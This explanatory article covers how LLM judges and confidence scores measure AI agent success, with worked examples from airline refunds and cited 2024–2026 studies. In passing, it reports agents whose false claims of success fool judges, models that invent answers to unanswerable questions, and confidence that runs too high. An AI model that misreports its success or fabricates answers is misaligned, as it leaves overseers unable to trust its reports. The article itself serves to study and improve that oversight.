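Suppose two booking agents both succeed on 60% of tasks. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both, but a specificity of 0.8 for agent A and 0.7 for agent B, perhaps because B's false claims sound more convincing. The judge passes 62% of A's runs and 66% of B's. If the company estimates the error rates from A's runs and applies them to both agents, A's corrected rate is 60% and B's is 66%. The correction widens the false gap between the agents from 4 points to about 6, because it divides the gap by $q_1 + q_0 - 1 = 0.7$. With a worse judge, the divisor would be smaller and the gap would widen more.

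*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. The table shows the biology results with Mistral Large as the judge. A positive number means Gemma did better.

| Estimate of the difference in accuracy | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | |
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
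| Error-rate formula, shared labels | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Error-rate formula, separate labels | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

With shared labels, the corrected estimate is further from the truth than the raw one and ranks the wrong model higher with high confidence. PPI++ ranks the models correctly but overstates the difference threefold, and its interval just misses the true value. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

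A company can check for this problem by estimating the error rates separately for each system, but the check isn't conclusive. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the error rates did not differ clearly, yet the formula with shared labels still wrongly put Qwen ahead by 9 points. PPI++ with separate labels gave a difference of about 1 point, and its interval included the true value. Fiedler computes the intervals by bootstrap, redrawing the labelled and unlabelled outputs many times and recalculating the estimate each time. When two systems attempt the same tasks, each redraw must keep both systems' results on each task together.

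*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an estimator that allows the judge's error rates to vary between groups of outputs. Of the methods Fiedler tested, PPI++ with separate labels for each system seems the safest for comparing systems, but it requires new labels for every new system.

A judge's error rates can differ between models even without bias towards a style or a model family. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge can rank models better than itself in reverse order. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions against its own answers, 80 of which are right. Model A is right on the same 80 and on 10 others, so it matches the judge on 90 questions, the 80 that both get right and the 10 that both get wrong. Model B is right on the 80 and on 15 others, so it matches the judge on only 85. B is the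 better model but scores lower, because the judge marks its extra right answers as wrong.

### How many human labels a judge can save

The value of a judge's verdicts for these corrections depends on their correlation $\rho$ with the human labels. With unlimited verdicts and the best weighting, $n$ human labels become as informative as

$$\frac{n}{1 - \rho^2}$$

labels without a judge. In the example with 100 labelled outputs, $\rho^2$ is about 0.50, so those labels can be worth at most about 200.

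Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method that removes the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives. For example, suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its runs and a judge gives the right verdict on 90%. A judge that passed every run would be just as accurate but would add no information. The most informative judge with this accuracy rejects all ten failures in 100 runs, but also ten successes. Its $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so with many verdicts, 100 human labels give as precise an estimate as 180 would without the judge.

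The result covers pass-or-fail scores and methods that give an unbiased estimate for each model. A slightly weaker version holds when the judge gives continuous scores. The limit doesn't apply to a judge that is more accurate than the agent, which is possible if the judge has a reference answer or can inspect the booking database. Larger savings may also be possible when one set of labels is used for several agents, but only if the judge has the same error rates for all of them. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when the leading models of the time judged much weaker ones.

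### When qualified people disagree

Both corrections treat the human label as the truth, but for some criteria no single label is right. If an airline asks whether its agent explained a fee clearly, some raters would accept only "yes", some only "no", and others would find either answer reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when these raters must choose one answer.

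Suppose 20% of raters accept only "yes", 40% accept only "no" and 40% accept both. If everyone in the last group picks "no" when forced to choose, 20% of the labels are "yes". If they all pick "yes", 60% are, although no rater's view of the explanation has changed. A judge that picks "yes" in such cases would appear to disagree with raters who pick "no", even when both would accept either answer. Prediction-powered inference would then "correct" the judge's average towards "no" to match the raters' habit.

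Collecting more forced choices can't recover the missing information. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the distribution of raters' actual views can be recovered from forced choices only if the options cover every possible view, for example by including "either answer is reasonable". Alternatively, raters can mark every answer they find acceptable. In simulations, one rating per output with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per output with an incomplete set.

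The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using sets of acceptable answers.

Disagreement among raters also affects escalation. When Jung and colleagues' judges declined to decide between two chat answers, an average of 82% of raters chose the majority's answer, compared with 90% when the judges did decide. If a company sends a declined case to one person, it gets a definite label that a second qualified person might well reverse.

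## Confidence scores and judges compared

Confidence scores and judges can both assess whether the same answer is right, so researchers can compute an AUROC for each. The two categories overlap. P(True), for example, has a model judge its own answer, but most studies count it as a confidence score. The results depend more on how much information the judge has and what its prompt allows it to do than on which category the method is assigned to.

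### Short answers

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) had GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro answer 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. They scored each answer by its agreement with 15 further samples and, for Gemini, by its token probabilities. Each model also judged its own answers and the other model's. The judges usually did worst. On Gemini's answers to SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.51 for the best judge. Of the SVAMP answers that the best judge accepted, 71% were right, barely more than the 70% for all answers.

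The prompt explains part of this. The judge could reply only "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure", so it had no room to work through the arithmetic. Having only three possible replies also produces many ties, which limit the AUROC. For example, a judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and rejects the rest, gets an AUROC of only $0.5 + (0.8 - 0.3)/2 = 0.75$. The result shows that a one-word check by an old model detects arithmetic errors poorly, but it is weak evidence about a current judge that solves the problem first.

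Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*. They tested token entropy and a "model-as-judge" on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge was not shown the answers. Its prompt asked it to rate each question's difficulty, from high school to postgraduate level, and told it not to answer. The judge had an AUROC of 0.49, which is about chance, while entropy reached 0.73 on biology for Phi-4 and 0.83 for Qwen 72B. The study therefore shows that this difficulty rating doesn't predict errors, but it didn't test whether a judge can recognise a wrong answer.

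The entropy results also vary by subject and model. For Phi-4, AUROC was 0.55 on mathematics and 0.50 on law, and for Qwen 72B it was 0.73 and 0.69. Sychev and colleagues attribute the pattern to reasoning, since entropy mainly reveals missing knowledge. Their data support this only weakly, because Phi-4's AUROC fell from 0.59 on questions that needed little reasoning to 0.53 on those that needed a lot.

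*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) offers a fairer comparison, covering three models and 500 questions from each of four datasets. The judges included the model that gave the answer, the other two models and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they rated answers on a graded scale. The table gives the AUROC of the best method in each family on two of the datasets. PopQA contains questions about people and things of varying fame. The token-probability family includes P(True).

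| Questions | Model that answered | Repeated samples | Token probabilities | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.810 | 0.791 | 0.844 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.653 | 0.675 | 0.651 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.655 | 0.670 | 0.627 |
| PopQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.666 | 0.695 | 0.770 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.744 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.787 | 0.686 | 0.728 |

The judge outperforms the confidence scores for Llama-3-8B, but does worse than at least one kind of confidence score for the two stronger models. The same happened on a third dataset, HaluEval. GPT-4o, which has far more knowledge than Llama, was the best judge of Llama's answers each time. Without a reference answer, a judge can detect errors only where it has the relevant knowledge, so its advantage shrinks as the model it grades improves.

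A judge's knowledge doesn't fully explain how well it predicts errors. On PopQA, Llama-3-8B was the best judge of GPT-4o's answers, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Llama may simply have approved answers about famous subjects, which GPT-4o also tends to get right, and a judge can predict errors well this way without being able to correct them.

### Which errors each method can catch

Chauhan explains the differences by sorting wrong answers according to whether the model repeats them and how probable their tokens are:

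| | Wrong answer varies between samples | Same wrong answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | repeated samples, judge | judge only |
| Low token probability | all three | token probabilities, judge |

A model that confidently names Sydney as Australia's capital in every sample belongs in the top right, and only a judge with the correct information can catch the error. When sampling and the judge disagreed about a wrong PopQA answer from Llama-3-8B, the judge caught the error 72% of the time, which is decent evidence for the scheme. Chauhan also found that answers about famous subjects fall mostly in the top right, as predicted, but that count includes correct answers, which are also consistent and confident.

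All three families failed on questions that nobody can answer. The models invented an answer about 90% of the time, and the best AUROC values for each family ranged from 0.48 to 0.59. GPT-4o's P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.33, which means it tended to rate invented answers above honest refusals. Chauhan argues that such failure is unavoidable because the judge has the same gap in its knowledge. That seems too strong, because a judge doesn't need to know an answer to check a written criterion such as "says that the answer is unknown", and the study used only a general rating scale.

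### Agent runs

Fewer studies directly compare confidence scores and judges on long work. Chauhan tests only short answers but proposes sorting each claim in a long answer the same way, since one report can contain both a common misconception and an invented date.

For agent runs, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare a commercial LLM judge with a new score based on token probabilities. The score uses two versions of a model, one after reinforcement learning, $\pi^*$, and the reference version it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

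$$A(s, a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ the next token and $\beta$ a constant from training. If training raised the probability of a token from 0.2 to 0.6, the logarithm is 1.10. A stock phrase with probability 0.95 both before and after training gets 0, so fluent wording alone does not raise the score. If the trained model exactly optimizes its training objective, $A$ equals the token's advantage, which is how much better the token is than the model's average choice at that point.

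This score predicted the success of whole runs better than the judge and the ordinary confidence scores did. But Oh and colleagues chose the best way of combining the tokens for each task, and that choice requires labelled runs. The score also requires token probabilities from both versions of the model, and most developers don't release the earlier one.

Stated confidence can work very well on finished research tasks. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) tested five open models on two sets of difficult web searches and one set of expert questions. The confidence the agent stated at its last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. On the web searches, it beat every method that compared eight complete runs, though this comparison covered only two models. Discrete semantic entropy did better on the expert questions.

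These figures are far above the 0.52 to 0.69 for stated confidence in customer service. This may be because the research questions have one short answer, and the agent often finds a page that confirms it. The wording of the request may also matter. In the customer-service tests, Oh and colleagues asked for the probability that the current response or action was correct, then compared the average reply with the outcome of the whole task. An agent can correctly report high confidence in each question it asks a customer and still fail to complete the booking.

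### Before the action or after it

Confidence scores gave almost no early warning of failure in the same research agents. Halfway through a run, no single score that Li and colleagues tested had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, on average 8.5 times per run in one dataset, so low confidence in a search they later dropped was weak evidence about the final answer. Restarting after a low-confidence run had finished worked better than intervening midway. However, restarting takes more computing and can't undo actions such as issuing a refund.

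*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2026) surveys systems that use a model's uncertainty while it works. Some abstain, some ask the user, and some draft an answer and call a tool only if the draft looks uncertain. Most of these systems decide whether to call a tool, but not how to handle errors in its output.

The table compares the methods on what usually decides their use.

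| | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | Repeated samples | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action? | yes | yes | only if sampling has no side effects | yes, if it reads the proposed action |
| Access | probabilities | text | text | text |
| Extra cost | almost none | a few tokens | a full answer or run per sample | one or more calls |
| Human labels | to recalibrate | to recalibrate | to recalibrate | to measure its errors |
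| Shares the model's errors? | yes | yes | yes | often, less so with outside facts |
| Output | a probability of the wording | a percentage, often too high | a degree of agreement | a grade or a verdict |

The page *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, from the 2025 paper's software library UQLM, rates the added delay as minimal for token probabilities, low to medium for judges, and medium to high for repeated samples. All the library's methods return a score from 0 to 1. For discrete semantic entropy, the score is one minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum. If nine of ten answers mean Canberra and one means Sydney, the score is $1 - 0.33/2.30 = 0.86$. The calculation does not ensure that such answers are right 86% of the time. Scores from any of these methods can be used as probabilities only after someone compares them with outcomes.

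### Three decisions for an airline's agent

Suppose the agent is about to pay a refund. A person can check it for $10, and a wrong refund loses the full amount $L$. If the refund is right with probability $p$, paying at once costs less on average when

$$(1 - p)L < 10.$$

With $p = 0.95$, the expected loss is $5 on a $100 refund and about $34 on a $686 one, so the agent should pay the first and send the second to a person. A judge can read a proposed refund before the agent pays it, but a "pass" or a grade of 9 out of 10 for both refunds gives no basis for this distinction. The agent needs to know what share of such refunds turn out to be right.

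The airline needs labeled refunds to establish that share. The $686 refund requires $p$ above 98.5%. To show this with 95% confidence, the airline would need about 200 accepted refunds with no mistakes. A $100 refund requires 90%, which would take 29. Those refunds must resemble the new ones. A judge can still veto a refund that violates a written rule, and a program can check the amount against the booking. Bouchard and Chauhan warn against using any of the scores in their agent study as a safety gate without testing it on the model and tasks in question. Until the airline has done such a test, it should keep having people decide large refunds.

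To find out which of two versions of the agent does better work on average, the airline should use a judge together with checks of the database. The judge's written criteria can cover consent and clear explanations as well as the final booking. Average confidence would be a bad substitute, because the version with the higher average may just be more overconfident.

Both versions should attempt the same tasks. Suppose that, of 400 tasks, both versions pass 250, both fail 90, the old version alone passes 20, and the new version alone passes 40. The new version leads by 5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of 3.8 points. With the same pass rates on two separate sets of 400 tasks, the margin would be 6.3 points and the lead could be due to chance. These margins account only for the uncertainty from which tasks were chosen. If the judge is more lenient towards one version, the airline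 needs human labels for both.

Choosing which conversations to review requires only a ranking, so calibration matters less. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations went badly and the staff can read 50. A random selection would find about 5 of the bad ones. If a judge flags 80% of the bad conversations and 10% of the good ones, it flags 170, and reading 50 of those finds about 24 bad ones. The 170 all have the same verdict, so a confidence score can help the staff choose which of them to read. The judge also misses 20 bad conversations, so the staff should spend part of their time on a random sample of the unflagged ones.

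Token probabilities could make this selection worse than random. In a preliminary test by Ma and colleagues, the sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.205 on airline tasks and 0.301 on retail ones. Someone who read the airline conversations with the lowest probability would mostly have found successful ones. Reversing the score isn't safe, because whether a high score goes with success or failure changes between models and tasks.

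### Combining them

One way to combine confidence scores with judges is to have a judge compare the outcomes of reruns instead of grading them, as Bouchard and Chauhan do in their agent study. The result seems fairly robust to the choice of judge. A larger model from the same family agreed with the original judge on 91% of pairs, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.06.

Labelled examples can also turn a judge's verdict into a probability. If $\theta$ is again the share of good outputs, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity, then

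$$\Pr(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\theta q_1}{\theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0)}.$$

With $\theta = 0.7$, $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.8$, an output that passes has a 91% chance of being good, and one that fails has a 23% chance. The 91% would be barely enough to justify paying the $100 refund. If the agent's success rate then drops to 50%, an output that passes has only an 82% chance of being good, although the judge hasn't changed, and the airline would pay refunds that it should check first. The conversion therefore needs new labels whenever the agent or its tasks change. Like Platt scaling, it also can't improve the ranking.

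An ensemble takes a weighted average of several scores, $\hat{s} = \sum_k w_k s_k$, with weights that sum to 1. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) fitted the weights to labelled answers and write that the ensemble typically beats its components. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that are accepted. For Gemini, however, the ensemble beat the best single score on only one of the six datasets (0.62 against 0.58 on GSM8K), tied on two and was slightly worse on three. The main benefit of an ensemble is that a developer doesn't have to guess which score will work, though they could also use the labelled answers to pick the best one.

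Combining the methods helps most when they miss different errors. Chauhan found that the judge and the token probabilities disagreed on 57% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's wrong answers to TriviaQA, so one of them caught the error in those cases. On the unanswerable questions, no weighting of the two raised the AUROC above 0.61.

The best way to combine a judge with a confidence score depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Suppose each flags 60% of bad outputs and 20% of good ones, independently of the other. Stopping a refund when either one flags it catches 84% of the bad refunds but delays 36% of the good ones. If staff review only the conversations that both flag, they catch 36% of the bad ones and review just 4% of the good ones.
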